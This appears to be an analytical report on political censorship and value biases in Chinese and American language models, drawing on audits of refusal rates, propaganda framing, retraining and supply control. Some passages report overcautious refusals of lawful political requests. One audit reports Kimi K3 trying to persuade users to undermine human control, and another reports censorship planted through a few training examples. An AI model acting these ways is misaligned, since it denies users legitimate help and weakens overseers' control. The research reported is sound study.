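CEIAS also asked each question only once per language, and OpenRouter can pass a request to different hosts, which may add their own instructions. The scoring didn't check facts, so an answer that described Kenyan politics wrongly would score 0 as long as it discussed only Kenya.

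Treatment of Taiwan was much stricter. CEIAS analysed answers about Taiwan separately and found heavy official framing in 81 percent of them. When CEIAS asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen began by saying that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

Qwen handled questions about most other countries better than questions about China. CEIAS cites a China Media Project investigation of the guidelines Qwen3 produced for itself before answering. These included keeping the answer positive and avoiding criticism when the question was about China, but being neutral and objective when it was about Kenya, Belgium or the United States.

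### How much the language matters

CEIAS found much more Chinese material in the Mandarin answers. On the ten most sensitive topics, the share of answers scoring 2 or 3 rose from 24 percent in English to 59 percent in Mandarin. GLM-5 changed most, from 8 to 62 percent, while Qwen 3.5 was at about 14 percent in both languages. GLM 5.2's openness in InfoOps Bench might therefore be limited to English, the only language in that test.

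A model that doesn't answer a question may still have the information, as an older model from the same company did when it refused questions in Chinese. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) put 32 sensitive questions about China to GLM-Z1 in English, and it gave detailed, historically accurate answers to all of them. When Frank used a smaller set of 16 questions in Chinese, the model refused some about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship.

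Language affects models from other countries too. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) trained a program to distinguish Chinese text that had passed through censorship from text that had not. They ran it on answers from the most popular models and found signs of censorship bias in every model. This fits Waight and colleagues' finding that American models favour Beijing more in Chinese. Ahmed and colleagues emphasise that people in the Chinese diaspora get answers shaped by censorship meant for people in China. A Chinese-speaking Malaysian may therefore get a more slanted answer than an English-speaking neighbour using the same app.

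Colville, Yang and colleagues report in *Guided Intelligence* that some Qwen models slant their English answers in ways that don't appear in Chinese. They tested models from ten companies, including models that other developers had built on Chinese ones, and found none completely free of what the Chinese Communist Party calls "guidance", the shaping of public opinion through selected information. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which counters foreign influence campaigns, paid for the study. The study is qualitative, so it doesn't measure how often slanted answers occur.

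### Why refusal rates can mislead

A model can stop refusing to answer questions and give more slanted answers. Frank tested several generations of Alibaba's Qwen models on the 16 questions in Chinese. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 for neutral to 5 for pure propaganda.

| Model | Release | Refusals | Average score of other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 6 percent | 4.33 |
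| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 25 percent | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 percent | 5.00 |

An audit that counted only refusals would rank the newest model as the least censored of the three. All three scored close to 1 on comparable events in the West, such as the shooting of student protesters at Kent State University in Ohio.

The result fits China's 2025 standard, which discourages unnecessary refusals. According to CEIAS, a model may wrongly refuse no more than 5 percent of the harmless questions in its compliance test. But Frank's evidence comes from one family of small models, and with 16 questions, a single refusal changes the rate by about 6 percentage points. AI judges are also unreliable on fine differences. In a related task with eight categories, they agreed with a human only slightly more than half the time.

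Other researchers have also noticed that counting refusals misses some censorship. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests answers about Taiwan's sovereignty, found both "hard" censorship, where the model refuses, and "soft" censorship, where it evades the question. Pan and Xu's method would miss many soft cases because it counts only short replies with phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot", though their separate measure of accuracy catches some of them. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tests models that interpret pictures, using images that include some censored from the Chinese internet.

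Frank also shows that small tests can be badly misleading. He measured how much more often models censored questions about China than matched questions about the West. For Kimi-K2, the difference was 88 points with eight questions of each kind, but only 9 points with 32 of each. For one version of DeepSeek V3, it fell from 75 points to −3. Much of the early evidence about Chinese chatbots came from journalists who tried a handful of questions, so it also deserves caution.

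Even large audits can give very different impressions of the same company's models, as the English results for Moonshot's Kimi show.

| Audit | Version | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | K2 | Extra censorship of questions about China compared with matched Western ones | 9 points |
| CAISI | K2 Thinking | Agreement with party talking points | 7 percent |
| CEIAS | K2.5 | Answers on sensitive topics in other countries that turned to China | 41 percent |
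| Liu and colleagues | K2.6 | Refusals to help with political activity in China | 85 percent |
| Quelle and colleagues | K3 | Posts about China-critical claims that Kimi refused or weakened, or that Moonshot blocked | 76 percent |

The table lists Kimi's versions from oldest to newest, but the five tests used different tasks, so the results don't show that Kimi became more censored. Kimi may well explain what happened at Tiananmen but decline to write a post about it. A figure for how censored a Chinese model is therefore means little without the task, the language and the version.

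### Tests in users' own languages

Most of this evidence is about Chinese politics and comes from tests in Chinese or English. Pan and Xu, CEIAS and Frank used only those two languages, and Quelle and colleagues used only English. Liu and colleagues translated some of their harmful requests into French, but not the ones that compared China with other places. CAISI's Spanish and Arabic tests, which covered the Communist Party's talking points, are the main exception. None of these six teams tested models in Swahili, Hindi or Indonesian.

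Findings in English may not hold in other languages. Kimi's low scores in Spanish and Arabic suggest that the strictest behaviour may be specific to Chinese. But models are usually trained on much less text in Swahili than in English, and if a Chinese model learned most of what it knows about a subject from Chinese text, its Swahili answer might reflect that text. The China Media Project's test of Sunflower in Luganda is one of the few in an African language, and its mixed results don't clearly support either possibility.

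Researchers have tested models even less on local politics. CEIAS asked general questions, such as how a country treats its opposition, and didn't check whether the answers were right. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service, whose work inspired the CEIAS study, reported that DeepSeek leaves out key facts about Estonia's security and adds Chinese propaganda. According to Fortune, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, tested ten models, including DeepSeek. Its political prompts covered China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Turkey and one other country with restrictive speech laws, but not Kenya or India.

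Researchers could adapt Liu and colleagues' method to fill this gap. They could ask Chinese and American models in Swahili for help with a petition in Nairobi, then repeat the request for Shanghai and an invented town. They could also ask about Kenyan subjects that matter to Beijing, such as the Chinese-financed railway from Mombasa, and about a comparable project with a different lender. If a Chinese model criticized the Chinese-financed project less than the other one, that would be much better evidence of a slant affecting Kenyans than another refusal to discuss Tiananmen.

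## Which values American and other models carry

An American assistant might favour Washington as consistently as DeepSeek favours Beijing, and tests built around Chinese censorship would mostly miss it. Models from Europe, Russia and the Gulf could have their own slants. Researchers have compared how models from different countries describe politicians, answer opinion surveys and refuse requests, and found that a developer's home country matters a great deal for some subjects and very little for others.

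### Descriptions of political figures

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) tested 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Their article appeared in a journal in 2026, but they questioned the models in late 2024.

Without mentioning bias, the researchers asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, such as the American whistleblower Edward Snowden. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". They did this in up to six languages, depending on which ones the model supported. They also had GPT-4 label the figures by political cause, such as human rights or nationalisation, to see what kind of person each model tended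 to praise.

American models asked in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models asked in Chinese did. The Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Western models generally favoured figures associated with equality, minorities and human rights, while the Emirati model Jais and the Saudi model Silma rated such figures lower. Russian models, including GigaChat from state-controlled Sberbank, favoured supporters of nationalisation, though they also rated both friends and critics of the United States fairly highly. Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, was unusually progressive in French and Spanish.

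Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, said in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) that the effects of these differences may be "relatively small" in isolation but could matter because so many people will use the models. The comparison also mixes the models' origin with the language they answered in. The Gulf models answered only in Arabic and English and the Russian ones only in Russian and English, while four of the six American models answered in all six languages. Since Waight and colleagues found that American models favour Beijing more in Chinese, part of the gap between Chinese models in Chinese and American models in English must come from the language.

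Models from the same country also differ. Among American models, Google's Gemini favoured progressive figures most, while xAI's Grok favoured those who stood for national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. In China, Baidu's model leaned towards China and Russia, while Alibaba's Qwen, the one most foreign developers build on, leaned more towards the United States and Europe.

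Buyl and colleagues included few African figures in their sample, tested no Indian models, and did not test any models in Swahili or Hindi. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how any of these models would describe a Kenyan opposition leader to a Kenyan.

### Opinion surveys for models

In 2023 Durmus and colleagues introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set of questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center for comparing a model's answers with those of people in different countries. The World Values Survey has polled people in more than 90 countries since 1981 on subjects such as religion, family and democracy. Researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice questions, usually many times, and compare the spread of its answers with the spread in each country.

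Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, describe the standard measure, which is based on how far a population's survey answers would have to move along the response scale to match a model's. Suppose 40 percent of Kenyans strongly agree with a statement, 40 percent agree, 15 percent disagree and 5 percent strongly disagree, while a model always answers "agree". To match the model, 55 percent of Kenyans would have to move one step and 5 percent two steps, an average of 0.65 steps. The longest possible move is three steps, so the distance is 0.65 divided by 3, or about 0.22, and the similarity is 1 minus the distance, or 0.78. That seems high for a model that never gives the answers 60 percent of Kenyans chose.

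Early tests, mostly of American models, found Western values. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which OpenAI's models gave Western European answers by default. Telling a model which country to speak for brought its answers closer to that country's in over 70 percent of cases, but did not remove the bias.

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that ten Chinese and ten American models all answered moral questions more like American people than like Chinese people. They asked the models whether 19 acts, such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism, are ever justifiable, and gave them a questionnaire on moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. They then compared the answers with those of thousands of people from the two countries.

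On the 19 acts, the models' priorities were closer to those of Americans than to those of Chinese people, by about 0.30 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical priorities. The gap was roughly 0.315 for American models and 0.285 for Chinese ones, so the developer's country hardly mattered. Like the Americans, the models were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese participants, and less accepting of corporal punishment. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, narrowed the gap only slightly.

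Haslett and colleagues can only guess at the reasons. About half the text on the web is in English, and some Chinese developers may have trained on American models' answers. Developers in both countries also train models to avoid causing harm, a concern that the American participants rated much higher than the Chinese ones did.

This result is compatible with the audits of Chinese censorship. Haslett and colleagues left out the questions on political regimes because the survey had no Chinese answers to some of them. A model can refuse to discuss Taiwan and still answer questions about divorce as Americans tend to. China's content rules seem to have affected models' answers about the Communist Party much more than the moral outlook they learn from English text.

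Czolgowski and Iyasele also found no home advantage when they asked three small models from Google, Alibaba and a Polish project to answer as 63 types of people in the United States, Poland and China. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B did worst on its own country. It was also by far the smallest of the three, which may partly explain its poor results.

Two other 2026 studies test newer models but measure something different. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests whether naming a country, such as Kenya or India, moves the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models towards that country's. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tests whether models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 can accurately describe where 40 countries stand on a map of values and how those positions have changed. A model that describes Kenyan opinion accurately could still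 give a Kenyan user advice that reflects American values.

Survey answers may also be too unstable to reveal much about a model's values. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

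Khan and colleagues also re-examined a study that made models choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria. The study's main findings disappeared once indifference was an allowed answer.

This criticism applies only partly to Haslett and colleagues' comparison, because the Chinese and American models answered in the same format. The comparison is better evidence that the two groups of models resemble each other than that either has a settled American outlook.

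### What American models decline

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tracked model refusals from July to September 2025. About every two weeks, they asked models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia articles on social issues, including 20 topics heavily censored in China. They also ran the articles through OpenAI's moderation filter, which flags harmful text. Encyclopedia articles should give a model little reason to refuse, so even low refusal rates are informative.

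| System | Refused or flagged, all articles | Refused or flagged, topics sensitive in China |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 percent | 4.9 percent |
| GPT-5 | 1.2 percent | 0.4 percent |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 2.4 percent | 5.2 percent |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5 percent | 31.4 percent |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7 percent | 30.5 percent |

GPT-4.1 had a higher overall refusal rate than DeepSeek, but the stated reason for about 70 percent of its refusals was that the article was too long. Without those, its rate would be about 1.2 percent. That reason isn't always convincing, because GPT-4.1 refused an article on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long but repeated more than 380 longer ones.

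OpenAI's refusals covered more varied subjects than DeepSeek's. GPT-4.1 most often declined articles about American politicians, especially Joe Biden. The moderation filter mainly flagged violence. One flagged passage was about the car accident that killed Biden's first wife and daughter.

Some refusal rates rose without any announcement. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two articles on abortion, the same week Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who distribute abortion pills. Dai and colleagues reran some of the abortion articles 100 times on GPT-4.1, which had also become stricter, and concluded that the increase was probably real. They couldn't tell whether OpenAI had changed a policy or whether politics was the reason.

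American models may also carry restrictions from other countries. In an August article in Fortune, Osmonbekov (2026) combined Waight and colleagues' study of state media in training data with one from the Oversight Board, which is independent of Meta, though Meta funds it through a trust. Only the first study is specifically about Chinese censorship, while in the second, China is one of five countries with restrictive speech laws.

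For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers asked ten models in March 2026 to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments. They asked in English from Australia, where such writing is legal. The models refused 34 percent of requests about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, and 14 percent of those about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

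| Model | Refusals, permissive countries | Refusals, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 percent | 59 percent |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7 percent | 35 percent |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 percent | 30 percent |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 percent | 30 percent |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 percent | 30 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 percent | 24 percent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 percent | 0 percent |

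On this test, which company made a model matters more than which country it comes from. The two DeepSeek models score between Claude and Grok, which are both American. But the averages cover requests about five restrictive countries, so DeepSeek could still be much stricter than its rivals on China alone. A model that refused every request about China and none about the other four would have an average refusal rate of only 20 percent.

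Taiwan was an exception among the permissive countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5 percent of those about the other four, perhaps because so much text treats Taiwan as a delicate subject.

The Oversight Board can't say why the models behave this way. Gemini 3 Pro often cited Thai and Cambodian laws against insulting the monarch, but a model's explanation of its refusals is unreliable. Developers may have trained their models to protect users from arrest, and the models may then apply the same caution to someone in Brisbane. The board's blog post *An Export We Don't Want* warns that models may be spreading such restrictions around the world. If so, an American company's model is applying Thai rather than American rules to users in other countries.

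### Promises of even-handedness

According to Osmonbekov, Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed and reported that Claude scored 94 percent on the company's own evaluation. The evaluation pairs requests from opposite sides of an American political dispute, such as requests for essays for and against the same policy, and another model judges whether Claude handled both equally well.

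A model can do well on such a test and still treat foreign governments unequally. In the Oversight Board's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five requested flyers against President Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. When it refused to write one against Turkey's president, it said it would not target any political figure, "regardless of country".

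Other companies have made different promises. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it would prioritize "intellectual freedom", and xAI aims to give users as much control as possible. The Oversight Board found no public commitment from Google comparable to Anthropic's, although Gemini 3 Flash was among the models least willing to give political opinions.

These policies lead assistants to answer the same question differently. When the researchers asked whether to support the Japanese government and insisted on a yes or no, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said users had to judge for themselves, while Grok 4 Fast said no. Some people would call Claude's answer neutral and others evasive. De Bie told Dolan that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved", because a model always has to choose what to emphasise.

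A company's promise would be more useful if it named a comparative test its model should pass. For example, the company could promise that its model will help equally with lawful criticism of any government, and outsiders could check this by changing only the country in a request. A ministry in Nairobi could ask vendors for the results, as American federal agencies can, and add Kenyan political parties to the test.

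### Are the exports equivalent?

Good evidence supports Kai-Fu Lee's view that every culture's models censor something. Buyl and colleagues found recognisable preferences in models from every region they studied, and American models refuse lawful political requests. On moral questions, the US may even export its values more than China does, since American values seem to reach users through Chinese models too. Haslett and colleagues suggest that AI could become a new channel for American liberal norms despite Beijing's demand for socialist values.

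Yaqiu Wang objects that a company's choice is different in kind from a state's order. *Artificial Authority* (2026) makes a related argument, that liberal democracies and autocracies build different assumptions about speech, accountability and control into their technology. An American company can drop a rule because customers complain or a rival does better without it, but a Chinese company can't safely drop a rule set by law.

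The best evidence for Wang's side is how models answer questions about their own countries' governments. The Oversight Board's researchers asked models whether leaders were doing a good job, deserved support or deserved protest. DeepSeek V3.2 was favourable to China's leaders and institutions in all 60 of its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 in 84 percent of 56. R1 was favourable to Turkey's leaders and institutions only 2 percent of the time, so it doesn't favour all restrictive governments. Grok 4 Fast was favourable to America's in 3 percent of 31 answers. The tests found no sign that American models shield their government as DeepSeek's models do, though American models may decline to discuss politics.

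Differences between companies in the same country also help to distinguish government orders from company choices. If a government orders companies to keep their models off a topic, those models should all avoid it. All four Chinese models in Liu and colleagues' experiment refused far more political requests set in China than in other countries, though GLM 5.2 wrote posts critical of Beijing, which shows that Chinese companies have some discretion. American models refused anywhere from none to well over half of the requests for flyers and limericks about restrictive countries, which is hard to explain by a common government order.

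The consistency of DeepSeek's refusals is weaker evidence. In Dai and colleagues' monitoring, DeepSeek switched between refusing and repeating the text on only 7 of the 3,121 articles in English and 3 in Chinese, compared with 173 for GPT-4.1 and 62 for GPT-5. One would expect this consistency from a fixed list of forbidden subjects, but a company can write such a list without a state order.

Informal pressure on American companies is harder to rule out. A phone call from an official would not appear in any law or contract, and its effect might look just like OpenAI's unexplained changes on Israel and abortion. The Oversight Board wants AI companies to publish government requests that affect their models' answers, as some social media companies already do for requests about posts. These reports would help distinguish government pressure from commercial caution if they included informal requests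 as well as legal orders.

The two kinds of restriction can look the same to a user in Nairobi, who can try another assistant when one refuses, but the difference matters to a government that pays for distribution. Beijing can expect most Chinese models to avoid or soften criticism of the Party, because the law pushes every developer in that direction. Washington can't expect the same consistency from any American models it subsidizes. They may spread liberal views on divorce and homosexuality, but Chinese models do too, and how the American models handle politics depends on which company wins the contract.

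## What receiving countries can change, and what suppliers keep control of

How much a ministry in Nairobi can change a foreign model depends mostly on whether it gets an app, an API connection to the supplier's servers or a copy of the weights. DeepSeek-R1 is the best-studied case because DeepSeek has offered it in all three forms.

### One question in three layers

When someone asks R1 about the Tiananmen massacre in DeepSeek's app, filters on the company's servers monitor both the question and the answer, and can interrupt or overwrite the answer, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). The user can't change these filters.

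A developer who connects a product to R1 through DeepSeek's programming interface avoids the app but still depends on DeepSeek's servers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the interface can return the notice "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. It also reports that on nearly all of the 99 most frequently censored topics, R1's written reasoning contained more words relevant to the question than its final answer did. Some of that gap would probably appear on harmless topics too, since reasoning tends to be longer than the answer.

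A developer who downloads R1's weights can run the model without DeepSeek's servers, but much of the censorship remains. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested R1 with 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, and it censored every answer on 66 of them. They also collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but that three other models did not treat as harmful. R1 refused only about 3 percent of these outright and answered the rest with stock statements favourable to China, such as that Taiwan has been Chinese territory since ancient times. Censorship in other models depends more on the official service. Naseh and colleagues found that Alibaba's QwQ-32B was stricter on its official website than as a download.

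Hosting Kimi K3 locally could remove Moonshot's filter, but most of the restriction on criticism of China seems to be in the model. In the test by Quelle and colleagues, Kimi fulfilled 24 percent of China-critical requests overall and about a third of those that got past the filter. If it had treated the blocked requests the same way, removing the filter would have raised the overall rate to roughly 33 percent, still far below the 88 percent for uncontroversial claims.

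The filter has a larger effect on subjects other than politics. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Kimi K3's responses to general safety prompts on Moonshot's service and on Together, an American host running the official weights. On Moonshot's service, 70 percent of the harmless prompts got no proper answer, compared with 4 percent on Together. Agarwal attributes the difference to Moonshot's filter because most of the failures were empty responses. However, this was a small audit by one person, and Kimi's reasoning was switched on in one setting and off in the other, so the host was not the only difference between the tests.

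Agarwal also found that Kimi behaved worse on Together in several tests. For example, it tried to persuade users to undermine human control in 95 percent of the relevant trials, compared with 7 percent on Moonshot's service. The missing filter and the missing reasoning could both have contributed. A country that hosts a model itself may lose useful protections along with the censorship, and would then have to replace them.

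Local hosting also leaves a model's political framing in place. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* covers nine open-weight models that interpret pictures, seven of them Chinese. The Chinese models gave answers that advanced Beijing's official account 1.6 to 3.2 times as often as the other two, depending on which AI judge scored them. Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of such an answer for both Chinese and non-Chinese models. Across four generations of Qwen, refusals fell while this framing increased. A developer who downloads the newest version may therefore see fewer refusals and wrongly assume that the slant is gone.

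Some effects may not look political. Just Security cites a finding by the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike that R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to the Party. A bank that uses the model only for programming would have no reason to run a political audit, so it would probably never look for these flaws' link to political subjects.

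Liu and colleagues point out that restrictions in the weights also pass into every product built on them. Their experiments couldn't separate the effects of the weights from those of the supplier's filters, but the open-weight models they tested also refused more requests about China than about other countries.

### What retraining changes

Whoever has the weights can retrain the model. The best test of how retraining affects political answers comes from Japan. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (2025), Ito and Takaguchi found 19 openly published models that six Japanese companies had built on Qwen or DeepSeek. They tested four of these, all based on Qwen, along with 17 Chinese models and four versions of Meta's Llama.

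The 300 questions came from a Chinese test set that checks whether models follow socialist core values. Ito and Takaguchi asked them in Chinese and searched the answers for phrases that signal a refusal or a reservation. On average, the Chinese models refused or hedged on 40.7 percent of the questions, the Japanese versions on 11.7 percent and the Llama models on 5.8 percent. Some of the Japanese versions also kept China's official framing.

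Retraining probably explains part of the drop from 40.7 percent, but the test doesn't show how much. The Chinese group included other companies' models as well as Qwen, so this isn't a before-and-after comparison. The researchers also cut off each answer at 100 tokens, roughly 75 English words, and asked in Chinese, which few customers of a Japanese assistant would use. Asking in Japanese might give quite different results.

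Perplexity retrained R1 to remove its censorship and called the result R1 1776. Naseh and colleagues tested R1 1776 and several DeepSeek models other than R1 on the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored.

| Model | Censored responses |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 percent (the researchers selected the prompts for this) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.4 percent |
| Six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers | 0.15 to 0.30 percent |
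| R1 1776 | 0 percent |

R1 1776 answered everything, but not always accurately. Naseh and colleagues also got uncensored answers from the original R1, and asked two OpenAI models which answers were more factual. One picked the original R1's answers 58 percent of the time and the other 62.5 percent. In one case, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. Anyone who retrains a model to remove its censorship still has to check its answers for accuracy.

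The low figures for the six smaller models suggest that distillation doesn't automatically pass censorship from one model to another. CTGT, a San Francisco company that builds custom models for financial firms, recently found the same with a newer model. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the company trained a model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. DeepSeek's model said there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while CTGT's model said the evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

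CTGT tested only one pair of models and doesn't know why the censorship failed to carry over. A likely reason is that developers usually distil a model to teach it mathematics, coding or finance, so the training examples include few political answers. When Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples, the new model censored 95.5 percent of its answers to other questions about Taiwan. A government that wanted its own restrictions in a local model could presumably add them with similarly few examples.

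The figures for the smaller models also cover only refusals and stock statements, so they would miss the fluent but slanted answers that Frank found in small Qwen models.

### Sunflower and AI Singapore's model

Most countries that retrain a Chinese model want it to speak their languages. Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sunflower* how Sunbird AI retrained Qwen 3 for Ugandan languages. Sunbird collected news articles, Bible translations and radio recordings, and scanned out-of-print books. It also trained the model to prefer correct facts about the region, for example that the king of Buganda is called the Kabaka. The larger of the two Sunflower models translated 24 of 31 Ugandan languages more accurately than any rival.

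The training described there targets language and local knowledge, so there is little reason to expect it to change how the model describes Xi Jinping. The evaluation mostly covers translation. The main evidence on Sunflower's political answers is still the China Media Project's short test in Luganda, which had mixed results. Without a full comparison with the original Qwen 3, nobody can say how much of the slant the Ugandan training removed.

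AI Singapore, a state-funded programme, builds a family of models called SEA-LION for Southeast Asian languages. In November 2025 it moved from Meta's models to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Alibaba provided technical support and 100 billion tokens of training text in the region's languages. AI Singapore supplied its own regional data and did the evaluation.

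Alibaba's influence on the newest version goes further than the base model. AI Singapore started from one Qwen model and distilled a much larger Qwen model into it, according to *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, its published description of the May 2026 version. CTGT's result offers little reassurance here because both the base and the teacher are Alibaba's. AI Singapore tested the model on language, cultural knowledge and following instructions. It warns that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and leaves that work to whoever uses it.

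None of these tests covers politics. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* describes a public exercise, organised by Singapore's media regulator, IMDA, to find harmful answers from four models. But participants looked for cultural stereotypes, and the SEA-LION version they tested was built on Google's Gemma.

AI Singapore has built SEA-LION on models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, and Sunbird has used both Qwen and Gemma. Researchers could ask each developer's Qwen and Gemma versions the same political questions in Indonesian or Luganda. Each pair would share a local team and much of its data, so a consistent difference in the answers would probably come from the base model. This test would cost little and would show more about what users in Jakarta or Kampala receive than another audit in Chinese would.

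### What the supplier keeps

People who use a hosted service depend on the supplier every day. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), which studies an online forum for people who run models on their own machines, cites one member whose work broke after the supplier changed a model without notice. Another calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest hosted service. The $20 excludes the price of the machine, which is the main obstacle for a school or clinic in Uganda. Large computing centres are also often more efficient for heavy workloads, according to the study.

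If a model's weights are open, a country can have a third company host it, so the developer alone can't raise the price or cut off access. But the host also affects the service. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) finds that hosts of the same model charge similar prices but differ in speed, how much text the model can handle at once and how they report errors. An audit of Qwen on one host in March may therefore be a poor guide to the service a ministry gets from another host in June.

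The developer also chooses the licence. Ito and Takaguchi think Qwen spread in Japan partly because its licence allowed commercial use with fewer restrictions than Llama's. A developer can release new versions on worse terms, as MiniMax did with its revenue-sharing licence, or stop offering them for download. AI Singapore moved from Qwen3 to Qwen3.6 within about six months. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, AI Singapore could keep the version it has, but that version would gradually fall behind, and AI Singapore would eventually have to start again on another company's model.

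### Could Beijing stop the downloads?

The Financial Times reported in 2026 that Chinese government agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether to keep letting foreigners download the weights of their models. Chatham House, which summarised the report in August, said that limiting downloads would make Chinese models less attractive and could reduce their popularity around the world. It would also undercut the diplomacy that these models support.

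The reports describe discussions but no rule. Beijing was still considering curbs in September, when Xi made his open-source offer to the BRICS countries. Chinese models still led open AI in Hugging Face's autumn report, published in late November, so foreign access had not ended by then, whatever the agencies had decided.

Export limits would affect future models much more than the copies already in Kampala or Singapore. Beijing could also let companies publish small models but keep the strongest ones at home or on hosted services. That would still suit many African developers, who often can't run the largest models.

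### American controls and suspensions

Washington has more power over hosted models because most leading American companies don't publish the weights of their best ones. The clearest example is the temporary suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. During the suspension, a Kenyan company that had built a product on the model would have had to find a replacement immediately or stop serving its customers.

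The US government has also considered controlling exports of model weights. A rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

Controls on chips matter more for most countries. A government that downloads Qwen to escape dependence on the United States will probably still want to run it on Nvidia chips, and the US government decides who may buy the best ones. By restricting those sales, it can make even a Chinese model harder to host locally. Running small models on older or Chinese chips reduces this problem.

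Open weights from American companies would also protect users against a suspension. The Scientific American article *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that OpenAI and Google publish some weights but offer their strongest models only through hosted services. The American start-up Thinking Machines released its first open model, Inkling, in July 2026.

### Building a national assistant

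South Korea has the most ambitious plan for a free assistant of its own. The programme, "AI for All", is meant to give every resident unlimited use of a chatbot and an agent that helps with public services. The science ministry opened bidding on 13 July 2026, and the programme will run through 2030, according to Stan (2026), in *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*. The ministry planned a trial version for September and the full service for December.

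*'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions* (Nam, 2026) reports that at least half of the models in each service must be Korean models that their developers trained independently. Each operator must also send at least 30 percent of its model use to Korean models from other companies. The government planned to supply each of two operators with 256 Nvidia B200 chips and expected the operators to invest as well.

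Nam estimates that 256 chips could serve about 18.4 million people a day. The estimate assumes a medium-sized model that produces 10,000 tokens per second on each chip, four questions per person per day, answers of 500 tokens, and peak demand six times the average. With both operators, the total would be nearly 37 million, more than the 23 million Koreans who use generative AI. But if people asked 20 questions a day instead of four, the total would fall to about 7 million. Larger models and agents that work through long tasks would reduce it further.

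Even South Korea, a rich country with its own chip industry, can't be sure of providing unlimited use. Its government has promised to help with running costs from 2027. There is little evidence yet on what the assistant will do for its users. *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (2026) argues that Korea still has to build the capacity to evaluate how such systems affect hiring, credit and public services.

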